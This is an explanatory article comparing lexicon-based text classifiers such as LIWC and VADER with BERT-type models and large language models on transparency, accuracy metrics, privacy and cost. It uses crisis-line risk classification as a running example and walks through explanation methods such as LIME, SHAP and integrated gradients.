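# Lexicon-based text classifiers and large language models compared on explanation, legal compliance and cost

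## The kinds of text classifier and what makes one transparent

A text classifier is a program that sorts writing into categories people have chosen in advance. Spam filters sort email this way, companies sort customer reviews, and crisis lines sort messages from people in distress. *Between Help and Harm*, a study of how chatbots handle mental health crises, uses six crisis categories, including suicidal ideation and self-harm, and a separate label for messages that show no crisis. A classifier usually computes a score for how strongly a text seems to belong to a category, then assigns the text to that category if the score is above a cut-off, called the threshold. Classifiers compute this score in very different ways, so it is easier to explain why a text got its score with some classifiers than with others.

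Crisis Text Line, an American charity whose volunteers counsel people by text message, began with a program that was easy to explain. According to the charity's *Embracing AI to Save Lives*, staff drew up a list of 50 words at its launch in 2013, mostly by instinct, including "die", "cut" and "suicide". The program searched each conversation's opening messages for these words and moved any conversation with a match to the top of the queue. In effect, the score was the number of matches and the threshold was one. A message like "I'm not suicidal, just depressed" went to the top because it contains a listed word, while "I am walking towards the bridge" did not because it contains none. Both mistakes are serious, but they take seconds to explain. The charity later replaced the list with a trained model that made fewer mistakes of both kinds. Its *Detecting Crisis* describes the next replacement,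 a group of neural networks, whose scores nobody can explain in seconds.

### Four families

*From Lexicons to Large Language Models*, a comparison of methods for measuring psychological traits in text, divides classifiers into four families. *Text Psychometrics* (Low, Mair and colleagues, 2026) covers the same topic for psychologists. An earlier version of that paper applies several methods to one invented message, whose writer describes "feeling all alone", calls therapy useless and adds "No one cares about me".

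A lexicon is a list of words and phrases, each assigned to a category or given a weight. The program counts matches. In the example from Low and colleagues, the message matches the loneliness list twice, so its loneliness score is 2. A rule-based classifier may add further steps, such as reversing a word's weight after "not", but people wrote all of them. Matching is literal, so a list with "worthless" on it will miss "unworthy". Lexicons can also be large. *Predicting imminent suicide risk in a crisis hotline chat using machine learning* (Levi-Belz, Grimland and colleagues, 2025), a study of the Israeli crisis chat Sahar, used 38 categories, some with 20 phrases and some with more than 400.

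Low and colleagues date the General Inquirer, an early lexicon-based program that counted thousands of words tied to psychological constructs, to 1960. They date its best-known successor, Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count (LIWC), to 1996. In 2014 C.J. Hutto and Eric Gilbert published VADER, a sentiment lexicon for social media with written rules for features such as negation and capital letters. Lexicons are still used despite several generations of newer methods. *From Lexicons to Large Language Models* notes that some researchers prefer them because they are easy to interpret and set up, and the Social Science Research Council describes helpline software that still ranks callers by scanning for keywords.

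Simple trained models also work from counts of words and phrases, but they learn from labelled examples how much each one should matter. Crisis Text Line's first replacement for its list used pointwise mutual information, a measure of how much more often two things occur together than chance would produce. In its standard form, for a phrase and the label "high risk", it is

PMI = log₂ [ P(phrase and high risk) / (P(phrase) × P(high risk)) ]

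If a phrase appears in 1% of all conversations and 4% of the high-risk ones, the ratio is 4 and the PMI is 2. A phrase with no connection to risk gets 0. Counsellors supplied the labels by filling in a survey after each conversation. By March 2017 the charity's algorithm included 9,000 words and word combinations, according to SPRC's *AI Figured out the Word People Text* (2017). Levi-Belz and colleagues' classifier falls between families because people wrote the lexicon, and then logistic regression, a standard statistical method, learned a weight for each category's count.

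BERT-type models are named after a neural network that Google released in 2018. A neural network passes its input through layers of arithmetic whose numbers come from training. BERT was pretrained largely by guessing hidden words in some 3.3 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). Developers then fine-tune such a model by training it further on labelled examples of their own task. In *An Explainable Artificial Intelligence Text Classifier for Suicidality Prediction*, Thomas, Lucht and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned XLM-RoBERTa, a relative of BERT trained on 100 languages, for the German youth crisis line krisenchat. Their system turns each message into 768 numbers, feeds the sequence of messages through further layers, and outputs a probability for each of three categories: not suicidal, suicidal thoughts, and more advanced steps such as choosing a method. No one picked the 768 numbers,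 and none has a name. To find out which words mattered, the team had to run a separate program.

Large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, generate text one token at a time. They can classify text when prompted, often zero-shot, meaning without labelled examples of the task. For the lonely message, Low and colleagues show a prompt that defines each construct and asks for a score between 0 and 1 with supporting phrases. Their sample output scores loneliness at 0.84 and quotes "feeling all alone" and "No one cares about me". These quotations resemble a lexicon's list of matches, but a lexicon's matches add up to its score, whereas the LLM's quotations are further generated text. Low and colleagues warn that such reasons can sound plausible without accurately reflecting the computation that produced the score.

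### What a person can follow

Anyone who promises an auditor a transparent classifier needs to define "transparent" first. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) found that researchers used words like "transparent" to mean several different things, and distinguished three of those meanings.

A model is simulatable if a person can take the input and the model's parameters and work through every calculation in a reasonable time. Lipton noted that this could refer to the size of the whole model or to the computation needed for a single prediction. The difference matters for text because nobody can keep 9,000 phrases in mind, but a twenty-word message will match only a few of them. If the score is a plain sum, a clerk with the list can look up those phrases and add their weights on paper, which is all someone needs to defend a single disputed score.

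Lipton also denied that rule-based systems and linear models are inherently interpretable, since an unwieldy list of rules may be harder to follow than a compact neural network. This is a fair criticism of lexicons with many interacting rules. The comparison is less favorable to the neural networks people use on text, because even a small BERT-type model processes every message with tens of millions of learned numbers.

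Decomposability requires each input, parameter and calculation to have a meaning that a person can understand. A weighted word count meets this requirement, but one of XLM-RoBERTa's 768 numbers does not. Understandable parts can still be misleading. In Lipton's example, flu vaccination may appear to raise or lower the risk of flu depending on whether the model also includes age and immune deficiency. Similarly, in the Sahar study, language about a specific suicide plan raised the odds that a chat was at imminent risk (odds ratio 1.77), while language about depressive symptoms lowered them (0.81). The second weight is easy to misread without knowing that Levi-Belz and colleagues were comparing imminent-risk callers with other suicidal callers, many of whom also talked about depression.

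Lipton's last kind, algorithmic transparency, concerns the learning procedure. Mathematicians can prove that training a linear model will settle on a unique solution, but they generally cannot prove this for deep neural networks. A handmade lexicon is not trained, so the nearest equivalent is a record of how people chose its entries. The methods vary widely. Crisis Text Line's staff chose entries by instinct. The Sahar team started from theories of suicide and validated questionnaires, read 200 chats to find more phrases, and had two specialists rate how well the phrases fitted their categories (4.14 out of 5 on average).

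Later papers have kept Lipton's terms but changed their meanings. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019) treats them as nested, so any simulatable model is also decomposable and algorithmically transparent. Crisis Text Line's list fits this poorly, because anyone could apply it by hand without learning why "cut" was on it. In *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026), algorithmic transparency means that the mathematical process from input to output is fully open to scrutiny. A neural network that anyone can download might meet that definition but would fail Lipton's. A buyer who sees the phrase in a vendor's brochure would therefore need to ask which meaning the vendor intends.

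Human judgement meets none of Lipton's three standards. A counsellor who ranks messages by reading them can give reasons afterwards, but no one can recompute the decision.

### Why people cannot follow it

Lipton's distinctions describe what a person could understand with full access to a model. In a 2016 article, *How the Machine "Thinks"*, Jenna Burrell, then at the University of California, Berkeley, named three reasons why people often do not understand these systems. The first is secrecy, when a company or a state hides how its system works. The second is lack of technical skill, since most people cannot read code or a table of regression weights. The third is complexity, when a system combines so many quantities at once, in ways found through training, that its workings do not match any form of reasoning that even an expert could carry out.

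Disclosure or an inspection by a trusted auditor deals with secrecy, and education or hiring someone with the right skills deals with lack of skill. These remedies do little about complexity.

A lexicon is therefore transparent only to people who can see its word list. If a vendor keeps the list confidential, the classifier is a black box to the person it scores, however simple its arithmetic. The vendor may have a decent reason for secrecy, because job applicants would surely learn to exploit a published list of favourable words, just as Lipton points out that people learn to manipulate credit scores once they know what goes into them. Still, the vendor can quickly end this opacity by showing the list to an auditor.

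The reverse holds for an open-weight model, one whose learned numbers anyone can download. A second krisenchat study, *Large language model performance versus human expert ratings* (Thomas, Elyoseph and colleagues, 2025), used Mixtral-8x7B, an open-weight LLM that is small and dated by 2026 standards. Anyone can inspect its roughly 47 billion numbers, though developers often release a model and keep its training text private. Publishing the numbers did not make the model less complex, so an engineer can print out every multiplication behind a risk rating and still be unable to explain the rating to the young person who received it.

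### Measuring whether the score is right

An explanation is worth little if the classifier is usually wrong, as Low and colleagues point out, so explainability has to sit beside some measure of performance. The Sahar study supplies real figures. Levi-Belz and colleagues had 312 chats at imminent risk, serious enough for the service to involve the police or child protection, and 2,997 from people at more general risk of suicide. They reported a recall of 49.2% and a precision of 46.7%. Applied to all 3,309 chats, those rates correspond to roughly these counts:

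| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imminent risk | 154 | 158 | 312 |
| General risk | 176 | 2,821 | 2,997 |
| Total | 330 | 2,979 | 3,309 |

Recall, which medical studies call sensitivity, is the share of true cases that the classifier finds, here 154 of 312. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are true, here 154 of 330. Lowering the threshold raises recall but usually lowers precision. A crisis line may accept many false alarms to avoid missing someone, since a false alarm only moves a person up the queue. An employer who investigates staff over flagged messages has much less justification for accepting false alarms.

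Accuracy, the share of all texts sorted correctly, is a poor guide when true cases are rare. Accuracy in the table is about 90%, but a program that never flagged anybody would score slightly higher. Crisis Text Line reported 90.2% accuracy for the model that replaced its word list, but did not give the share of imminent-risk conversations in the test, so the figure is hard to interpret. Its other results, 52% fewer false alarms and a 13% lower miss rate than the old list, are more informative.

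The AUC (area under the curve) is the chance that the classifier scores a randomly chosen imminent-risk chat higher than a randomly chosen general-risk chat. It does not depend on a threshold. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ordering gives 1. The study's AUC of 0.688 means that the model correctly orders roughly 69% of the about 935,000 such pairs in the table.

Precision also depends on how common the true cases are, which makes published figures risky to compare. If half of the Sahar chats had been at imminent risk, the same hit and false-alarm rates would have given a precision of about 89% instead of 47%. Researchers often balance their samples in this way for good statistical reasons, but precision measured on such a sample would not hold for a live queue. For the Mixtral study, Thomas and colleagues drew 25 transcripts from each of four risk levels and relied mainly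 on a measure that allows for the balancing.

### Four properties that are easy to confuse

People who favour lexicons tend to give four reasons together: anyone can explain the score, the text stays within the organisation, the same text always gets the same score, and the classifier costs almost nothing. A lexicon often has all four properties, but a classifier can have any of them without the others.

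Whether a classifier is explainable is a separate matter from where it processes data. The XLM-RoBERTa classifier for krisenchat ran on a single Linux machine with 16 GB of memory and a 4 GB graphics card, so no message had to leave that machine, but the model was a black box that needed a separate explainer. A lexicon on a vendor's website produces a score that anyone can check, but the text goes to another company. Privacy can also fail in ways unrelated to the classifier. Popular Science's *One of the biggest suicide prevention hotlines amends its data-sharing practices* reported that Crisis Text Line, after public criticism, stopped sharing "scrubbed" conversation data with Loris.ai, a for-profit spinoff from its founder. Crisis Text Line's *Code of Conduct* forbids volunteers from entering texters' messages into outside AI services for any purpose.

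A classifier is repeatable if it gives the same text the same score every time. LLMs usually pick each token with some randomness, which a setting called temperature controls. To measure how much the ratings varied, Thomas and colleagues had Mixtral answer each of 16 questions about a transcript 30 times at each of three temperatures and with each of three styles of prompt, which produced 4,320 ratings per transcript. Setting the temperature to zero removes most of the randomness, but Low and colleagues note that small changes in a prompt's wording can still alter an LLM's performance considerably. A fine-tuned BERT-type model with frozen weights is repeatable for practical purposes, but that doesn't make it easier to understand. A lexicon can also stop being repeatable if its owner edits the list without keeping the old version.

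Mixtral is free to download, but the repeated ratings used so much computing power that the team processed only 100 of its 439 labelled cases. A lexicon runs on any office computer, but specialists had to spend time writing and checking the Sahar lexicon. By contrast, someone with a prompt and access to an LLM can start scoring the same day.

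## How a lexicon score is calculated and traced

A lexicon-based program scores a text in a fixed sequence of steps. It splits the text into words, looks each one up in its lexicon, applies any written rules, adds up the results, usually rescales the total and compares it with a threshold. Anyone can record what happened at each step, and that record is the score's trace. LIWC has almost no rules and VADER has many, so they can score even a short phrase like "not very good" differently.

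### LIWC counts words

The LIWC (2018) manual describes how the 2015 version works. The program reads one word at a time and searches its dictionary for a match. When it finds one, it adds one to the count of every category that lists the word, so a single word can raise several scores. It then turns most of the counts into percentages:

category score = 100 × (words matched in the category ÷ all words in the text)

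LIWC's help page gives the example of a blog with a positive emotion score of 4.20, which means that 4.20% of its words were positive emotion words. A 500-word post with 21 such words would get this score, and anyone with LIWC's list of positive emotion words could check it by finding those 21 in the post.

This method ignores the words around a match. Hutto and Gilbert (2014) pointed out in *VADER* that LIWC gives "The food here is exceptional" and "The food here is okay" the same score because each contains one positive word. The method also ignores negation. Hutto and Gilbert list "good" among LIWC's positive emotion words, so "not very good" has one positive word out of three and scores 33.3. Such errors matter a lot to someone disputing the score of one message, though they may matter little in an average over thousands of texts.

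### VADER adds weights and rules

Other lexicons give each word a weight. Dima, Foulds and colleagues (2025), in *You've Changed*, describe the general method as adding up the weights of the words in a document:

s = w₁n₁ + w₂n₂ + … + wₖnₖ

Here n is the number of times a listed word occurs and w is its weight. If every weight is 1, the sum is the number of times listed words occur in the text. VADER's weights run from −4 to +4, with "okay" at 0.9, "good" at 1.9, "great" at 3.1 and "horrible" at −2.5.

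VADER adjusts each word's weight according to the words around it before adding the weights. The constants below come from *Source code for nltk.sentiment.vader* (Hutto, Klein and colleagues), the version of VADER in NLTK, a free Python library for working with text.

| Feature of the text | What the program does |
|---|---|
| Intensifier, such as "very" | Moves the weight 0.293 away from zero |
| Dampener, such as "slightly" | Moves the weight 0.293 towards zero |
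| Intensifier or dampener further back | Uses 95% of the 0.293 at two words' distance and 90% at three |
| Negation up to three words before | Multiplies the weight by −0.74 |
| Scored word in capitals, in a text not all in capitals | Moves the weight 0.733 away from zero |
| "But" | Halves the weights before it and multiplies those after it by 1.5 |
| Exclamation marks | Move the total 0.292 away from zero for each mark, up to four |

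Some of these constants come from an experiment in which Hutto and Gilbert wrote six to ten variations of each of 30 tweets, changing features such as capitals or punctuation, and had 30 people rate how strong the sentiment was. Capitals moved the ratings by 0.733 on average, and words like "extremely" by 0.293. The first exclamation mark added 0.291, the second 0.215 and the third 0.208, so the program overstates the effect of the later ones by using 0.292 for each mark. Hutto and Gilbert do not explain how they arrived at −0.74 for negation, so an auditor can confirm that the program used this number but cannot learn from the paper why they chose it.

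The code also contains rules beyond the five in the paper, such as a separate check for "least" and fixed values for seven idioms, including −1.5 for "kiss of death". Anyone who wants to reproduce a score exactly has to work from the code.

After adding up the adjusted weights, VADER squeezes the total into a range between −1 and 1:

compound = s ÷ √(s² + 15)

A total of 1 becomes 0.25 and a total of 7 becomes 0.875. The formula preserves the sign and order of the totals but, unlike LIWC, doesn't divide by text length. A long review containing twenty words as mild as "okay" would therefore score 0.98, while a short one containing a single "great" would score 0.62. The project's notes, reproduced in ecosyste.ms' *VADER-Sentiment-Analysis*, refer users to a demonstration that splits longer texts into sentences and scores each one.

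The last step uses thresholds to turn the compound score into a label. In those notes, a score of 0.05 or more is positive, −0.05 or less is negative, and anything between is neutral.

### "Not very good", step by step

The program first splits the phrase into "not", "very" and "good". It would also drop any one-letter words, so in "not a good" it treats "not" as standing right next to "good". Of the three words here, only "good" has a weight. The program adds the intensifier and then applies the negation:

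1.9 + 0.293 = 2.193

2.193 × −0.74 = −1.623

−1.623 ÷ √(1.623² + 15) = −0.386

The result is below −0.05, so the label is negative. An auditor could receive all of this in a short log entry:

```
text: "not very good"
good +1.900 | "very" 1 word before: +0.293 = 2.193 | "not" 2 words before: × −0.74 = −1.623
sum −1.623 | compound −0.3865 | cut-offs ±0.05 | label: negative
```

A developer has to add the logging for this entry, because the NLTK version of VADER returns only the compound score and the negative, neutral and positive shares of the text (here 0.567, 0.433 and 0). This is a small job, since the program has already calculated every value in the entry. The log should include the raw sum because the individual words' contributions add up to it, but not to the compound score.

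The trace also shows that VADER scores "not very good" as worse than "not good", because it strengthens "good" before reversing it. Without "very", the sum would be 1.9 × −0.74 = −1.406 and the compound score −0.34. Many readers would probably take "not very good" as the milder criticism.

A complete log entry also needs the threshold and the program's version. vaderSentiment's documentation page *About the Scoring* puts the cut-offs at ±0.5 instead of ±0.05, which would make "not very good" neutral. The score itself can change between versions. For the sentence "Today only kinda sux! But I'll get by, lol", the sample output in vaderSentiment's *Python Code Example* is 0.2228, while the project's notes give 0.5249.

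The gap arises only because one version applied the "but" rule to this sentence and the other did not. "Sux" has a weight of −1.5, which "kinda" reduces to −1.207, and the exclamation mark adds 0.292 to a positive total. If "lol" has a weight of 1.8, the sum without the "but" rule is 0.885, which normalises to 0.2228. The rule halves the weight before "But" and multiplies the one after it by 1.5, giving a sum of 2.389, which normalises to 0.5249.

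### Sentences the rules get wrong

Hutto and Gilbert found that looking at the three words before a scored word catches nearly 90% of the negations that reverse its meaning. Their example of a negated sentence is "The food here isn't really all that great". The NLTK version gives it a clearly positive score, and the trace explains why:

- "great" has a weight of 3.1
- "that", one word before, changes nothing
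- "all", two words before, changes nothing
- "really", three words before, adds 0.293 × 0.9, for a total of 3.364
- the compound score is 0.66

The trace contains no negation step because "isn't" is four words before "great" and the program checks only the three preceding words. If it checked four, the score would be −0.54.

Other sentences fail for different reasons. The scores below follow from the NLTK code.

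| Sentence | What the trace shows | Score | Score with the fault fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The service was hardly good | "Hardly" is on the list of dampeners, so it only takes 0.293 off "good" | 0.38 | −0.34 |
| The film was kind of horrible | The program subtracts 0.293 for "kind of" even from a negative weight, which strengthens "horrible" | −0.58 | −0.50 |
| The food was good but the service was not good | The second "good" has no negation step | 0.70 | −0.29 |

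In the last sentence, the program finds each word's position by searching for its first occurrence. When it reaches the second "good", it checks the words before the first "good" and misses "not". The published rules would give a negative score, so a clerk who applied them by hand would notice the error.

A small edit can usually fix a fault like this, but it may cause new errors. Looking four words back instead of three would catch "isn't" in the restaurant sentence, but it would also reverse more words that the negation doesn't apply to. Looking back three words already causes this error. The program ignores the comma in "We did not wait long, great service", applies "not" to "great" and scores the sentence −0.51. Anyone who changes a rule therefore needs to rescore a set of old texts and check which results change.

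Outsiders can find faults by reading the code as well as by checking scores. According to a comment in *vader sentiment word*, in a version of VADER for the R programming language, one test for "least" could never work because it needs to compare two words and the program passes it only one. The NLTK version contains the same faulty test, but it does no harm there because a separate rule handles "least".

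### Lexicon counts as inputs to a trained model

A common extension keeps the lexicon but uses a statistical model to weight each category. *Psycholinguistic Analyses in Software Engineering Text* (Sajadi, Damevski and Chatterjee, 2025) reviews 43 studies that used LIWC on text related to software development. Some of them used LIWC scores as inputs to trained models, for instance to predict whether a post on the programming forum Stack Overflow would be deleted. The Sahar crisis chat classifier, which uses logistic regression, is another example.

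Logistic regression multiplies each category's count c by its learned weight w. It adds the results to a starting value b, called the intercept, and converts the total into a probability p:

z = b + w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₖcₖ

p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−z))

Each category's contribution to z is its weight times its count. The Sahar study's odds ratios can serve as an illustration. A weight is the natural logarithm of an odds ratio, so 1.77 for language about a specific suicide plan becomes 0.571, and 0.81 for depressive symptoms becomes −0.211. Suppose that each ratio applies to one matched phrase, that the intercept is −3, and that a chat matches only these two categories:

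| | Count | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intercept | | | −3.000 |
| Specific suicide plan | 2 | 0.571 | +1.142 |
| Depressive symptoms | 3 | −0.211 | −0.633 |
| Total (z) | | | −2.491 |

The probability is about 7.6%. The two phrases about a plan contributed 1.142, which multiplies the odds by 3.13 (1.77 squared). Without them, the probability would have been 2.6%. The same contribution would have raised a probability of 50% to 76%, so its effect in percentage points depends on the starting probability. An explanation should give either the effect on the odds or the probability recalculated without the phrases.

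Developers often rescale the counts before training by subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation, a measure of spread. Each category then contributes its weight times its rescaled count. A category with no matches can still affect the score, because zero may be well below average. Someone's score could therefore rise because of words they did not use, and the explanation would make sense to them only if it included the average.

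Contributions can be misleading when categories overlap. Suppose that two categories nearly always match the same messages, perhaps because they share many phrases. If their counts are equal, weights of 0.6 and 0 produce the same total as weights of 2.0 and −1.4. Training could produce either pair, and a slightly different set of examples might change which one it produces. With the second pair, an auditor would see one category raising the score sharply and the other lowering it, although the two measured almost the same thing. Every contribution would be arithmetically correct, but it would be misleading to tell someone that the second category had counted in their favour. Developers can reduce this problem by merging such categories or by using a training method that discourages large opposing weights.

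### Where a lexicon's transparency weakens

LIWC's four summary measures are harder to check than its word counts. LIWC-22, the 2022 version, scores analytical thinking, clout, authenticity and emotional tone from 1 to 99 by combining other categories. According to its help page, the formulas are proprietary, but users can compute the measures from the research articles behind them. Sajadi and colleagues disagree, writing that the precise calculations are unknown and that LIWC's other outputs are all transparent. The articles probably give an auditor only part of what is needed, because LIWC converts each result to a percentile, and reproducing that would also require the average and spread the company used.

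Dima and colleagues trace LIWC's clout measure to five studies in which people of higher status used "I" less and "we" and "you" more, and its authenticity measure to five studies of deception, including one with a mock crime. LIWC's help page now describes authenticity more as a sign of how little people monitor what they say than as a sign of honesty, and it notes that prepared speeches tend to score low. By the company's own account, an employer who took a low score as evidence of lying would be misreading the measure.

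Hutto and Gilbert describe LIWC's dictionary as proprietary, while VADER's code and word list are free for anyone to use and republish. Before buying a licence, an organisation that plans to defend LIWC scores should find out whether it may show the relevant dictionary entries to an auditor or the person scored.

An open list can also be too long for anyone to read in full. VADER has just over 7,500 entries. In January 2021 a user reported on the project's GitHub *Issues* page that some words appeared twice with different sentiment values. The NLTK program reads the list from top to bottom and replaces a word's earlier entry with the later one without a warning. A clerk who stopped at the first entry would get a different score from the program's and might not know why. A script can find duplicates in seconds, but a person has to judge whether a word's weight is badly chosen.

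A word's weight also doesn't show how much the raters disagreed about it. Ten raters scored each candidate for VADER's list from −4 to +4, and Hutto and Gilbert kept those with an average other than zero and a standard deviation below 2.5, which is a generous limit on that scale. For a word just under the limit, the average has a standard error of about 0.8, so if the average is 0.5, another ten people could easily have put it below zero. Hutto and Gilbert also told the raters to choose the score they thought most other people would choose, which made their answers more alike.

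According to vaderSentiment's *Resources and Dataset Descriptions*, the project's word list includes the average, standard deviation and individual ratings for every word, but the program uses only the average. An auditor can look up how much the raters disagreed about a word that decided a score. The raters saw each word without a sentence, so the auditor cannot tell from the ratings whether the word had the same meaning in the disputed text. Other lexicons may have no record of individual ratings, particularly if one person or a language model chose the weights.

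People also do not always use the access they have. In Sajadi and colleagues' review, 26 of the 43 papers did not formally evaluate LIWC on the kind of text they studied, even though several researchers had raised concerns about how it handles technical vocabulary. Recomputing a score from a trace can prove that the program followed its rules, but people have to read and label a sample of a developer's messages to test whether those rules measure anxiety or anger in them.

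## Getting an explanation from a BERT or GPT-style model

VADER scores "not very good" in three lines of arithmetic that a clerk can check. A BERT-type model also computes a score from those words, but with far too much arithmetic for anyone to follow. Explanation methods replace that arithmetic with something shorter, such as each word's share of the score, a paragraph of reasons or a list of patterns active inside the model. All of these are approximations or guesses, so an auditor needs to know how reliable they are.

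### From a sentence to a score

The standard small BERT has 12 layers. A version fine-tuned for sentiment would process "not very good" like this:

1. The program splits the phrase into tokens and adds a marker at each end, which makes five tokens.
2. It looks up 768 learned numbers for each token and adds others that record the token's position.
3. In each layer, an operation known as attention updates every token's numbers with a weighted mix of the numbers from all five tokens. The model calculates these weights afresh for each text. A small neural network then transforms each token's numbers separately.
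4. After the last layer, the program transforms the opening marker's numbers once more, multiplies the resulting 768 numbers by learned weights and adds them up to get a total for each class.
5. A function named softmax turns the totals into probabilities.

The sum in step 4 is much like the logistic regression in the Sahar study, but its inputs are 768 unnamed numbers instead of phrase counts, and each number depends on every token in the text. The numbers for "good" are different after "not" than after "very", so the model can handle negation without a written rule, but it has no fixed weight for "good" to look up.

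The 12 layers hold about 85 million learned numbers, and the model uses nearly all of them once per token. Five tokens therefore require more than 400 million multiplications, which would take a person over 13 years at one per second. Attention and the other non-linear steps make the effect of one word depend on the others, so the layers can't be merged into a single weight for each word in each position. They could be if the model only multiplied by fixed numbers and added.

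A prompted LLM starts in a similar way, but the instruction and the text enter together as one string of tokens, so the wording of the instruction affects every later calculation. The model then computes a number z for every token in its vocabulary, and the program converts these into probabilities, with T as the temperature:

p(token i) = e^(zᵢ/T) ÷ Σ e^(zⱼ/T)

A GPT-style model picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The LLM in Low and colleagues' example produced its loneliness score of 0.84 this way, so the score is not a sum that an auditor can split into parts. A reasoning model is an LLM that writes out intermediate steps before it answers. Those steps may contain thousands of tokens, and each token can influence the answer.

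The attention weights in step 3 record how much each token drew on the others, but researchers disagree about whether they explain a prediction. Sarthak Jain and Byron Wallace argued in *Attention is not Explanation* (2019) that they do not, after finding that the weights often agreed poorly with other measures of a word's importance and that very different weights could produce nearly the same prediction. Sarah Wiegreffe and Yuval Pinter replied in *Attention is not not Explanation* (2019) that a model learns its attention weights together with its other parameters, so swapping in different weights afterwards proves little. They added that whether attention counts as an explanation depends on what one expects of an explanation. Both pairs studied older networks with one layer of attention. The small BERT has 12 sets of weights in each of 12 layers, or 3,600 weights for five tokens. By the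 later layers, the numbers at "good" already contain information from "not", so a large weight there does not show that the model relied on the word "good" itself.

### LIME deletes words and fits a simpler model

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations. It needs only the text and a way to get scores for altered versions of it, so it works on a hosted model that returns a numerical score. LIME deletes words at random, scores each altered text and then looks for a simple weighted word count, g, that comes close to the real model, f, for texts similar to the original. It does this by minimising

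Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))² + Ω(g)

Here z is an altered text and π(z) is a weight that shrinks as z becomes less like the original. For text, Ω(g) limits how many words the explanation may use. The user gets a short list of words, each with a positive or negative weight.

Such a list can expose a bad model even when its accuracy is high. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it sorted 94% of unseen posts correctly. LIME showed that it relied on words like "Posting" and "Host", which come from message headers. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class.

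LIME can fail when words interact strongly, because no weighted word count will then match the model well, even for similar texts. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest measuring the mismatch and showing it to the user. The result also depends on which words the program happened to delete and on how fast π(z) shrinks. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) warns that users should not overlook the sources of uncertainty in these explanations. An organisation that keeps a LIME explanation on file should therefore keep the settings and the random seed, the number that determines the deletions.

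### Shapley values share out the score

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payoff among players who cooperate. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, applied them to classifiers under the name SHAP. The words are the players and the score is the payoff. To find a word's share, the method adds the words one at a time in every possible order and averages how much the score changes when that word arrives. As a formula, with F as the set of all words in the text and S as any set that leaves out word i:

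φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (|F| − |S| − 1)! ÷ |F|! ] × [ f(S with i) − f(S) ]

Suppose that a sentiment model gives these scores:

- no words: 0
- "not": −0.1
- "good": 0.8
- "not good": −0.7

Two words can arrive in only two orders:

| Order | Change from "not" | Change from "good" |
|---|---|---|
| "not", then "good" | −0.1 | −0.6 |
| "good", then "not" | −1.5 | +0.8 |
| Average | −0.8 | +0.1 |

The shares add up to −0.7, the score of the whole phrase. Lundberg and Lee proved that, among methods that give each word one share, only Shapley values meet three conditions. The shares must add up to the score, a missing word must get a share of zero, and a word's share must not fall if the model changes so that the word contributes at least as much in every context.

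Calculating Shapley values exactly requires a score for every subset of the words, or 1,048,576 scores for a 20-word sentence. SHAP programs estimate the values from a sample of the subsets. Lundberg and Lee's Kernel SHAP does this using LIME's regression, with weights chosen so that the regression yields Shapley values.

A program also has to decide how to represent a missing word. Kernel SHAP usually assumes that the inputs are independent of each other, which is false of words in a sentence. With text, programs often delete the missing words or replace them with a blank token. Either way, many of the texts they score are fragments unlike anything in the model's training data, and the model's scores for these fragments are included in the average.

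For a linear model with independent inputs, Lundberg and Lee's formula reduces to w × (x − average of x). A clerk would calculate the same contribution by hand for a lexicon whose developer subtracted the average from each count. Sampling and the choice of blanks become a problem only when the model is too complex to read directly.

### Integrated gradients follow the model's slope

Integrated gradients avoid deleting words. The method starts from a baseline, often a row of blank tokens, and moves gradually towards the real text by changing the numbers that represent each token. Along the way it measures the gradient, meaning how steeply the score rises or falls as each number changes. For input number j, with x as the real text and b as the baseline, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, give a formula that for a single baseline becomes

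φⱼ = (xⱼ − bⱼ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(b + α(x − b))/∂xⱼ dα

Programs approximate the integral by averaging the gradient at a number of points, then add up each token's 768 results to get one share per token. As with Shapley values, the shares add up to a known total, which here is the difference between the real text's score and the baseline's.

The method needs access to the model's gradients. An organisation can get these from its own BERT-type classifier or an open-weight LLM, but generally not from a hosted model. The explanation also depends on the choice of baseline, and no text is obviously neutral. A point halfway between a blank and "good" isn't a word, so the method partly measures how the model responds to input it will never receive.

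### Methods can disagree about the same score

The methods already disagree on the invented scores for "not good". Integrated gradients need a smooth model, so the score here is −0.1n + 0.8g − 1.4ng, where n (for "not") and g (for "good") run from 0 (word absent) to 1 (word present). This formula matches all four scores above.

| Method | "not" | "good" |
|---|---|---|
| Delete one word from the full phrase | −1.50 | −0.60 |
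| Shapley values | −0.80 | +0.10 |
| Integrated gradients from an empty baseline | −0.80 | +0.10 |
| LIME, all four texts weighted equally | −0.80 | +0.10 |
| LIME, weights of 1 for the full phrase, 0.5 for one word and 0.1 for none | −1.22 | −0.32 |

Every method ranks "not" as the more important word, but they disagree on whether "good" raised or lowered the score. The calculations are all correct. Deleting "good" tests its effect when "not" is present, while Shapley values also count its effect when "not" is absent. A writer who saw the +0.10 for "good" might keep the word, although removing it would raise the score from −0.7 to −0.1. The equally weighted LIME model is off by 0.35 on all four scores, so reporting that error would have warned the user.

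Such conflicts also occur with real models. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) applied six explanation methods, including LIME, Kernel SHAP and integrated gradients, to a neural network that sorted news sentences by topic, and compared the 11 words each method ranked as most important. For most pairs of methods, fewer than 10% of those words held the same position in both lists. This test is strict, because one extra word at the top of a list can push all the others out of place. When order was ignored, the highest agreement the paper mentions was 0.61, between two closely related gradient methods. The network was an LSTM, an older design than BERT, so the exact figures may not carry over.

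Krishna and colleagues also interviewed 25 data scientists who used these methods at work, and 21 of them had often found that the methods gave conflicting explanations. In 86% of the responses to a separate survey, people either resolved such conflicts by an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know how to resolve them. An organisation can fix one method and its settings before anyone disputes a score, so that it at least avoids choosing the explanation that suits it best.

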